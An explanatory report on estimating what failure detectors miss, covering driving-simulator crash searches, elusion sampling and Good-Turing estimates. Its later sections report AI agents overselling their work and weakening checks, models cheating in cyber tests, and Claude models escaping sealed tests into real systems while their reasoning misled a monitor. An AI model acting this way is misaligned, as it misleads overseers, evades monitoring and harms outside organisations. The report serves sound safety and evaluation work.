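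Unreported searches make detectors look better than they are. Suppose 20 teams use the same tool on 20 different benchmarks, with a 5% chance of finding a new flaw in each. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers will see a tool that appears to work every time. Zhong and colleagues describe three benchmarks, and the tool they used led to a flaw in all three. Readers would need to know about any other benchmarks the researchers searched to calculate a success rate.

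CAISI reports some of its empty results, such as the models it never caught looking up newer code on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues also report the size of their open-ended search, which made 25 discoveries in 431 projects. That rate, about one for every 17 projects, helps anyone planning a similar search judge how much it might find.

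## Searching simulators for new collisions

A driving simulator calculates where every vehicle is at each moment, so it can record collisions automatically. Researchers looking for new collisions can therefore run thousands of tests without needing people to confirm each collision, as they would for cheating in agent logs. They can also test situations that are too dangerous or rare to try on a road. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that an automated car would have to drive over ten billion miles for researchers to draw statistically sound conclusions about fatal collisions.

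### Replaying fatal crashes with an automated driver

Scanlon and colleagues, who work at the driverless taxi company Waymo, tested its software. They found 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with no usable records and those involving only vehicles or roads that their method did not cover, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how the vehicles had moved, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why.

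In each crash, one road user made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. The researchers call this person the initiator and call anyone who had to react a responder. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 52 simulations with the software as initiator and 39 with it as responder.

If the original driver was speeding, software that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore calculated where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and timed the automated car to reach that point when the other vehicle did. They started the automated car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. The other vehicle then followed its path without reacting. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst outcome.

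As initiator, the software avoided all 52 collisions without any emergency manoeuvre, mainly by driving normally. For instance, it stopped at red lights and stayed in its lane. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 collisions and reduced the severity of four others, in which a vehicle turned left across the car's path. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the car from behind, as in the original crash.

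These results show how the software handles crashes that people have had, but not crashes that only an automated car would cause, because the police records contain none. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that relying on so few crashes could lead developers to fit the software to them. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) presents the study to the public as encouraging evidence that the technology could improve road safety. That reading is reasonable, but the study tests a car on recorded crashes and does not test a method for finding new ones.

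Later projects make such replays easier to repeat and extend. *TRACE* (2026), which is unrelated to the collection of agent logs with the same name, rebuilds 52 crashes from US government data in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Other teams can run their own driving software in these scenes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also puts an automated car into recorded crashes, then searches for dangerous new variants of them.

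### How Foresee searches around near misses

Foresee is a tool that searches for collisions without starting from a crash. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, describe how it takes a simulated drive in which nothing went wrong and looks for moments when something nearly did:

1. It lists the road users that came near the car, using a radius of 10 metres for vehicles and 50 metres for pedestrians.
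2. It picks out those that crossed the car's path. For the others, it slightly alters the car's recorded speed and turning rate, and checks whether any altered path passes within 2 metres of them.
3. It ranks these encounters by risk and cuts a clip of six or ten seconds around the riskiest.
4. It changes the nearest road user in each clip, either by swapping it for another model or by giving it a random steering angle. It then runs the clip again to see whether the car crashes.

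In one example, a slow vehicle approaches the car's path but never meets the car. When Foresee replaces the slow vehicle with a faster one, the two collide.

Naziri and Stocco tested two research driving systems, Transfuser and InterFuser, on routes in four simulated towns in CARLA. Foresee found 115 previously unknown collisions in 1,079 test cases for Transfuser (about 11%) and 176 in 1,307 for InterFuser (about 13%). The collision rate varied widely by town. For Transfuser, Foresee found one collision in 143 tests in one town and 68 in 407 in another.

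In a fifth town, the researchers estimated how much Foresee misses, an estimate that is rarely possible with agent logs or software. They altered the scene around every second of every InterFuser drive, not only the risky moments. With ten-second clips, this exhaustive search found 233 collisions in about 66 hours, while Foresee found 94, or 40% as many, in about six hours.

The 40% comes from dividing one total by the other without matching individual collisions, so it is not quite a recall figure. The 233 is also incomplete, since the same exhaustive search found 271 collisions with six-second clips. Both searches changed other road users in only two ways, so neither could find a collision that requires, say, an extra vehicle.

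Forecasting helped much more on InterFuser than on Transfuser. The researchers found 33 collisions for InterFuser when they chose moments at random and 94 when they used Foresee. For Transfuser, they found 21 at random and 28 with Foresee, so altering the scenes, even at random moments, accounted for most of the collisions found.

### What Foresee added to DriveFuzz

Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee after DriveFuzz, an existing tool that mutates whole driving scenes. In each of two rounds, DriveFuzz searched first, and Foresee then searched the routes where DriveFuzz had found no failures. For Transfuser, DriveFuzz found 37 failures and Foresee added 17. For InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 and Foresee added 31.

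Foresee therefore found failures that DriveFuzz had missed in those rounds, but DriveFuzz might have found some of them with more time. DriveFuzz's second round found 16 new failures for Transfuser on routes where its first round had found none. The results also can't support a capture-recapture estimate of how many failures remain, because Foresee skipped the routes where DriveFuzz had just found failures.

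Naziri and Stocco report another 30 new collisions for Apollo, a driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, though their breakdown shows 25 collisions and five cases in which the car got stuck. In 21 of the 25, the car hit an object such as a wall or pole. When another vehicle moved into Apollo's lane, Apollo planned a sharp swerve, and its steering then wobbled more and more until the car left the lane. This fault would not appear in a record of human crashes. But if it caused most of the 21 collisions, as the researchers' explanation implies, the search mostly found the same fault repeatedly.

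### Many collisions of few types

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that most search tools favour scenes in which vehicles nearly hit each other. A tool that finds one near-collision keeps producing variations on it, so the raw count rises without adding much new information.

Their method first searches for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. It favours scenes with many conflicts, even if none is close to a crash. In a second stage, it adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to shorten the gap in arrival times until there is a collision.

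They compared this method with two earlier ones, AV-Fuzzer and MOSAT, by testing Apollo on a straight road with two other vehicles. They ran each method three times, with 1,600 searches per run, and the table gives the averages.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision | Searches to reach the first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
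| MOSAT | 266 | 9 | 7 |

The new method found twice as many types of collision as AV-Fuzzer, although the total number of collisions was almost the same. Its advantage over MOSAT is less certain. The new method found 9, 12 and 11 types in its three runs, so its worst run only matched MOSAT's average. MOSAT was also the quickest to find a first collision.

The conflict stage seems to account for much of the variety. Without it, the method found 197 collisions of seven types.

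Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions into types by watching how the vehicles moved, and they list the subjectivity of this sorting as a weakness. In one type, another vehicle starts to move into Apollo's lane but turns back, and Apollo fails to slow in time. In another, the vehicle completes its lane change but travels more slowly than Apollo, which again fails to slow in time. An engineer might trace both types to the same fault. To reduce the subjectivity, people who don't know which method produced each collision could sort them, and the researchers could report how often the sorters agree.

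### Counting types with a formula

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) replaces human sorting with a formula. One language model writes driving scenes, and a more capable one gives it advice when progress stalls. Each scene contains the car under test and two other vehicles, and lasts up to 60 seconds, divided into six steps. At each step, the scene's script gives each of the other vehicles a target speed and one of eight positions around the car under test.

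A scene's fingerprint is the set of these 12 instructions, with speeds grouped into bands of 10 mph. The difference between two scenes is their Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (instructions in both fingerprints) / (distinct instructions in either).

Two scenes that share 11 of their 12 instructions have 13 distinct instructions between them, so the distance is 1 − 11/13, or about 0.15. The average distance over all pairs of scenes was 0.55 for Teach-to-Crash, compared with 0.34 for PAFOT, which searches with a genetic algorithm, and 0.52 for ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulator.

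The researchers also count "failure clusters", meaning distinct fingerprints among the scenes that ended in a collision. With the car travelling at up to 60 mph, Teach-to-Crash found about 409 collisions per run in about 405 clusters, so nearly every collision counted as different. Changing one vehicle's target speed from 29 to 31 mph is enough to create a new cluster.

The fingerprint also includes instructions that the vehicles never carry out. A collision ended the simulation, on average after 17 seconds, during the second of the six steps. Two scripts that differ only in their last four steps could therefore produce the same collision and still count as two clusters.

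These definitions give very different totals. Naziri and Stocco sort collisions into five classes by what the car hit and from which direction, so they can report at most five. Chen and colleagues found up to 12 types in a run on a straight road, and Ghazal and colleagues found about 400 clusters. The Jaccard measure is repeatable and helps detect a search that keeps generating the same script, but it compares the tests rather than the faults they expose.

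### Whether the car could have avoided the collision

A search can force a collision by placing another vehicle where no driver could miss it. To separate such cases from useful ones, Ghazal and colleagues examine the last two seconds before impact. They call a collision avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or enough clear road ahead to stop. The stopping distance in metres is

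*v*² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5,

where *v* is the car's speed in metres per second and 6.5 is the assumed braking rate. At 60 mph this is about 57 metres, and at 48 mph about 37 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time.

They applied the rule to CARLA's built-in autopilot at two speed settings. The table gives the share of collisions that it classed as avoidable.

| Search method | Autopilot at 60 mph | Autopilot at 48 mph |
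|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |

Slowing the tested car from 60 to 48 mph doubled the share for Teach-to-Crash and more than tripled it for ChatScene, which overtook PAFOT. The share therefore depends on the setup as well as the search method. Teach-to-Crash's lead is also uncertain, because its share had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs at 60 mph and was less than two points above ChatScene's at 48 mph.

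Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result "weak evidence" that a collision exposes a weakness developers could correct. Reporting the share is still better than leaving it out, because a raw count would have included the roughly 60% of Teach-to-Crash's collisions that the rule classed as unavoidable at the higher speed.

### When drivers disagree with the rule

Many driving violations involve no collision, such as failing to slow for a red light. Finding these automatically requires a rule for what the car should have done. AutoMT uses language models to derive such rules from traffic codes. It then edits real road footage, for example by adding a red light, and compares a driving model's speed and steering before and after the change. If the rule requires the car to slow down and the model does not slow enough, AutoMT reports a violation. This is a form of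 metamorphic testing, which Cui and colleagues used on static analysers.

In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 licensed drivers to judge 118 of these cases. The table shows each outcome as a share of all cases.

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% | 44.1% |
| Rule reported none | 19.0% | 36.9% | 55.9% |
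| Total | 48.3% | 51.7% | 100% |

The drivers and the rule agreed on 66.2% of cases. Random answers with the same totals would agree on about 50%.

If the drivers' judgments are treated as correct, the rule's precision is 29.3 / 44.1, or about 66%, and its recall is 29.3 / 48.3, or about 61%. Liang and colleagues call the 14.8% a false positive rate, but it is a share of all cases. Of the cases in which drivers saw no violation, the rule flagged 14.8 / 51.7, or about 29%.

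Some disagreements arose because the rule was too simple. In one case, the car slowed for an added red light, which satisfied the rule, but the drivers expected it to stop. In another, AutoMT added snow and the car kept its speed. This violated the rule, but the drivers thought the speed was safe.

The drivers are an uncertain oracle too, because their agreement with one another was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A safety team would have to settle what counts as a safe speed in snow before deciding whether the rule or the drivers were right.

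### What a collision flag records

The meaning of a "collision" flag depends on the simulator. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) studies indoor robots that follow written directions in the Habitat simulator. The paper's benchmark, VLN-SAFE, uses Habitat's own collision flag. Habitat raises this flag when a forward movement stops short at the edge of its navigation mesh, a map of the floor areas where the robot's body fits.

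The flag therefore does not mean that two bodies touched. It does not record speed, force or damage, so brushing a wall counts the same as driving straight into it. It also misses any object absent from the mesh.

Some projects instead infer a collision when the robot tries to move forward but stays almost exactly where it is. In Habitat's usual setting, a robot that meets a wall slides along it, so it keeps moving and the test records no collision. Across six navigation systems, the test missed 78% to 88% of the trips in which Habitat had flagged contact. For one system, ETP-R1, 42% of successful trips included a collision by Habitat's flag but only 6% by the movement test.

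The sliding also hides the consequences of contact. When Pham and colleagues made walls stop the robot instead, the success rate of the OmniNav system fell from 67.5% to 31.4%.

Whether a guard reduces collisions can also depend on how they are counted. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks forward steps it predicts will end in contact. With walls that stop the robot, the guard cut the number of colliding steps for a system called CMA from about 300 per trip to six. But if an unbroken run of colliding steps counts as one collision, the number rose from 3.6 to 5.8, because the guard broke long periods of pushing against a wall into several short contacts.

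### From a simulated collision to a fault on the road

Naziri and Stocco call a collision previously unknown when it comes from altering a drive that the car had completed safely. The car's developers may already know about the weakness that caused it, so they would have to confirm that the weakness is new. In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported collisions in Apollo 7.0, although Naziri and Stocco had already used Apollo 8 in 2025, so developers would also have to check whether the later version still has the same faults.

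A simulated collision may also depend on behaviour that is rare or impossible in real traffic. Foresee's random steering angle can take any value that CARLA accepts, including a full turn of the wheel, although Naziri and Stocco describe its changes as small. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) addresses this problem with CrashSim, and reports that the human drivers in its simulated crashes brake and react much as drivers do in real ones. This makes the other traffic more believable, but developers still have to check that the tested car's simulated sensors and handling match those of the real vehicle.

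Simulated traffic can make a search miss collisions as well as find false ones. Most searches test one automated car among vehicles that follow a script. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted one, with the same start and destination, the two cars react to each other and collide, a failure that a search with scripted traffic cannot find however many scenes it tries.

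These searches also don't measure how often a car would crash on the road. Foresee found collisions in 11% of its tests of Transfuser because it chose the riskiest moments of each drive and then made them worse. To convert that figure into collisions per mile, researchers would need to know how often each altered scene occurs in real traffic.

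## Auditing deployed detectors and what they left unflagged

A team that already uses a detector can estimate how many violations the detector misses by reading a random sample of the cases it did not flag. The sample can contain violations that nobody has reported, so the team does not have to assume that unknown violations resemble known ones.

Lawyers use this check when they search a company's files for documents that the other side in a lawsuit has requested. They call it an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of sampled documents that are relevant, as the law firm Hunton explains. In *City of Rockford*, the parties had agreed to search by keyword, and a US judge required them to check a random sample of the documents that contained none of the keywords, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*.

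### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a detector has found 200 confirmed violations and left 100,000 agent logs unflagged. Reviewers read 1,000 of the unflagged logs, chosen at random, and find no violations. If 0.3% of the unflagged logs contained a violation, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the elusion rate is therefore about 0.3%, or 300 missed violations. The detector may have missed nothing, but its field recall could be as low as 200 / (200 + 300), or 40%.

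If a sample of *n* cases contains no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/*n*. Finding one violation in the 1,000 logs would raise the upper bound on missed violations to about 470 and lower the minimum recall to about 30%.

The same elusion rate can correspond to very different levels of recall. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example in which reviewers find three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. The 95% interval for the elusion rate is 0.06% to 0.81%, or 60 to 810 missed documents. Recall is between 83% and 99%, which implies that the search had already found about 4,000 documents. If it had found only 200, the same number of missed documents would mean much lower recall.

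### Why rare violations make sampling expensive

To show that the detector that found 200 violations has a recall of at least 90%, the team would have to rule out more than 22 misses. To do that, reviewers would need to read about 13,000 of the 100,000 unflagged logs without finding a violation.

*Difficulty of Recall Estimation* (Darrell, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for estimating recall from a random sample of all the documents, flagged or not. A margin of error of about five percentage points requires a sample with about 400 relevant documents, which means reading about 400 / prevalence (the base rate) documents. In one search described in *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (e-Discovery Team, 2012), the estimated prevalence was 0.13%, so the rule would require reading about 308,000 documents.

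A team can find more missed violations for the same effort if it reviews a larger share of the unflagged logs with high risk scores. Suppose the detector missed 100 violations, of which 80 are among the 5,000 unflagged logs with the highest scores and 20 are among the other 95,000. A simple random sample of 1,000 logs would contain one violation on average. If reviewers instead read 500 randomly chosen logs from each group, they would find about eight.

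To estimate the total, the team weights each find by the number of logs that one reviewed log represents, which is 10 in the high-scoring group and 190 in the low-scoring group. Over repeated samples, this estimate would vary about a third less than one from simple random sampling.

The improvement comes almost entirely from near misses. If reviewers find no violations in the 500 low-scoring logs, up to about 570 could remain in that group, compared with 300 among all unflagged logs when reviewers find none in a simple sample. The detector would probably give a low score to a type of cheating it does not recognise, so a team mainly worried about unknown types should devote more of its review to low-scoring logs.

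### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 70%, finding no violations in a sample of 1,000 logs allows for up to about 430 missed violations instead of 300, and the minimum recall falls from 40% to 32%. The team can estimate the recognition rate by mixing confirmed violations into the sample without telling reviewers which they are. But this only measures how well reviewers recognise known types of violation, and reading more logs will not reveal a type that looks harmless to every reviewer.

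Reviewers' false positives also matter when violations are rare. A reviewer who wrongly marks one harmless log in 200 as a violation would report about five violations in a sample of 1,000 unflagged logs that contains none. Extrapolated to 100,000 unflagged logs, that would give an estimate of about 500 missed violations. A second person should therefore check every apparent violation.

Reviewers can also dismiss a case that the detector correctly flagged. ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. Under the definition of elusion testing that the law firm Sidley quotes from a patent case, the sample already includes documents that reviewers rejected, as well as those that matched no search term.

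Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports the same problem with the environments, or practice tasks, used to train its models. Automated monitors flagged environments that let a model cheat, but human reviewers dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Sampling only unflagged environments would not have revealed the mistaken dismissals.

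### Estimating how often a new type will appear

An elusion test counts missed violations, whatever their type. A team may also want to know how likely the next run is to show a type of failure that it has never seen. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 runs, sort the failures into types, and find that 12 types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next run shows an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / runs = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

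To see why, imagine removing one run at random and treating it as the next one. It shows a new type only if no other run contains that type. If the 12 types came from 12 different runs, this is true of 12 runs in 10,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this method to fuzzing by treating each path through a program as a species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million. At that rate, finding the next new path would take about 15 minutes.

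No input crashed the library. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, because a crash would have counted as a new path. The bound is loose because most new paths do not crash. If the inputs were independent, the 3/*n* rule would give a tighter bound. Good-Turing is more useful once some failures have appeared and the team wants to know how often to expect another type of failure.

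Even if the true chance of seeing an unseen type is only 0.12% per run, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 runs will show one. The estimate doesn't indicate how serious that type would be.

The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures into types. If they merged the 12 types seen once into three types seen four times each, the estimate would fall from 0.12% to zero.

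### What the discovery rate assumes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as future runs. Fuzzers such as AFL violate this assumption by design, because they use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. Böhme found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate, and limited every statistical claim to the inputs AFL could generate. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), later research found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk for such fuzzers.

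A developer who recalculates the estimate after every run, and stops testing as soon as it looks low enough, may stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

Their method works like a gambler betting that the chance of an unseen type of failure has fallen below some value *u*. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

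1 + λ × (*u* − *x*),

where *x* is 1 if the run showed a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is a stake between 0 and 1. If the true chance is still *u* or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. Doing so is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below *u*. With *u* at 1% and the full stake, this takes about 300 consecutive runs without a new type.

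Such a gambler would lose 99% of the money on a single new type. Li and colleagues therefore spread the money over many stakes and start new bets at every run, so early discoveries do not ruin later bets. They tested the method on real sessions with coding agents. Their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checks, and even tighter than one valid for only a single check.

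Li and colleagues still assume that test inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An extension lets a developer sample tasks differently from how they occur in deployment, if the difference is known. The method also needs a rule for what counts as an unseen failure. One option is to call a failure unseen if none of the developer's existing fixes would prevent it.

Replacing the model invalidates the estimate even if users keep asking for the same things. The new model may respond to the same task differently, so a failure the old model never produced can become common. Runs of the old model are no longer a random sample of what the system will do, so the developer has to start counting again. An elusion test has the same problem because its sample comes from logs of the old model.

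### Coding agents in real use

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used a language-model judge to search 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

The judge, Claude Opus 5, checked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the log supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product.

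| Source | Behaviour | Sessions judged | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Monitor evasion | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce | Overselling | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers ran the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases it rated severe, and revised the instructions. They also compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled sessions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and then decided whether to overturn it, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

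These checks mainly target false positives, which can easily distort a rate as low as 1.9%, but they give little information about misses. At the measured rates, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to estimate recall. The researchers found lies of omission especially hard to spot, because the judge had to check the whole log for something the agent had not done.

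The rates also depend heavily on who was using the agents. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1.1%. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. The 1.9% rate is therefore evidence that severe monitor evasion occurs in real work, but a poor prediction of the rate at a company with different rules.

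### Cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

A month earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* had measured cheating in the institute's own cyber tests. In these tests, a model must find a secret string in a simulated computer system. Hacking is part of the task, so the institute counted an action as cheating only if it broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's scope. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat.

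A language-model monitor read the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had identified by hand. This miss rate is another way of stating recall on known cases, so UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for all five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). If the monitor had caught 80% of the cheating identified by hand, a reader might correct the 14.1% to about 17.6%. The corrected rate would still leave out cheating that neither people nor the monitor could recognise.

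The kinds of cheating varied widely between models, so a discovery rate estimated from one model's runs would be a poor guide to another's.

Asking models about their conduct and reading their reasoning also worked badly as ways to detect cheating. When the institute asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its own.

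The institute also reads logs by hand for all its published capability tests, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This manual review is stronger evidence than the absence of flags from a monitor, but it depends on how well the readers recognise cheating.

Reading a few logs can also reveal problems worth searching for. In an earlier review of 6,390 cyber-test logs, UK AISI staff read a sample of failed attempts and noticed that some models were refusing tasks. A text search then found one refusal phrase in 30% of one model's logs. The staff did not sample the logs in a way that could put an upper bound on how common other problems were, and the institute listed such sampling as a possible improvement.

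### How Anthropic found four incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this disclosure led Anthropic to begin checking, on 23 July, whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three previously unknown incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

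The earliest of the three dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that supplied the tests, had known that the test environment had internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected the activity either.

Anthropic monitored other uses of its models but had a gap in its coverage of evaluations, especially those built by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations, some in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of logs afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of them.

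The July search missed an incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to choose which logs to examine overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while gathering logs for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. A scan of the runs revealed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A detector's recall on the logs it reads can therefore overstate its recall in deployment if some logs never reach it.

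Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs, including non-cyber tests and training runs. An initial filter selected 9.2 million logs with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, before Claude reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of high recall. Even if the incidents were independent and unknown to the search's designers, four out of four would put the lower 95% bound on recall at only 47%. The first stage is a better reason for confidence, because a model that enters an outside system will usually leave an address in its log. The second stage depends on Claude recognising what happened. An elusion test could hardly check that stage, since the four incidents involved only seven runs, or about one log in 69 million.

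### Replaying the incidents on existing monitors

Even the people who found these incidents had difficulty recognising what kind of failure they were. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, after further experiments, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written.

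One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents on several monitors. The table includes two of them, auto mode and the offline monitor. Auto mode checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor reads logs afterwards and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
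|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

Anthropic concluded that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated and the activity as permitted. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions. In the internal model's case, the reasoning helped the monitor, which would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed and described the harm.

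Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop users from carrying out attacks with Claude, would have blocked all three incidents. But they reacted to the hacking exercise itself, and flagged many actions before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in cyber tests because they would flag too much legitimate activity. These results therefore don't show that the classifiers can distinguish an attack on a real organisation from an authorised exercise.

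New monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment also reliably caught the incidents. Anthropic built them after discovering the first three incidents, so the replay confirms that the monitors work on the failures that prompted them.
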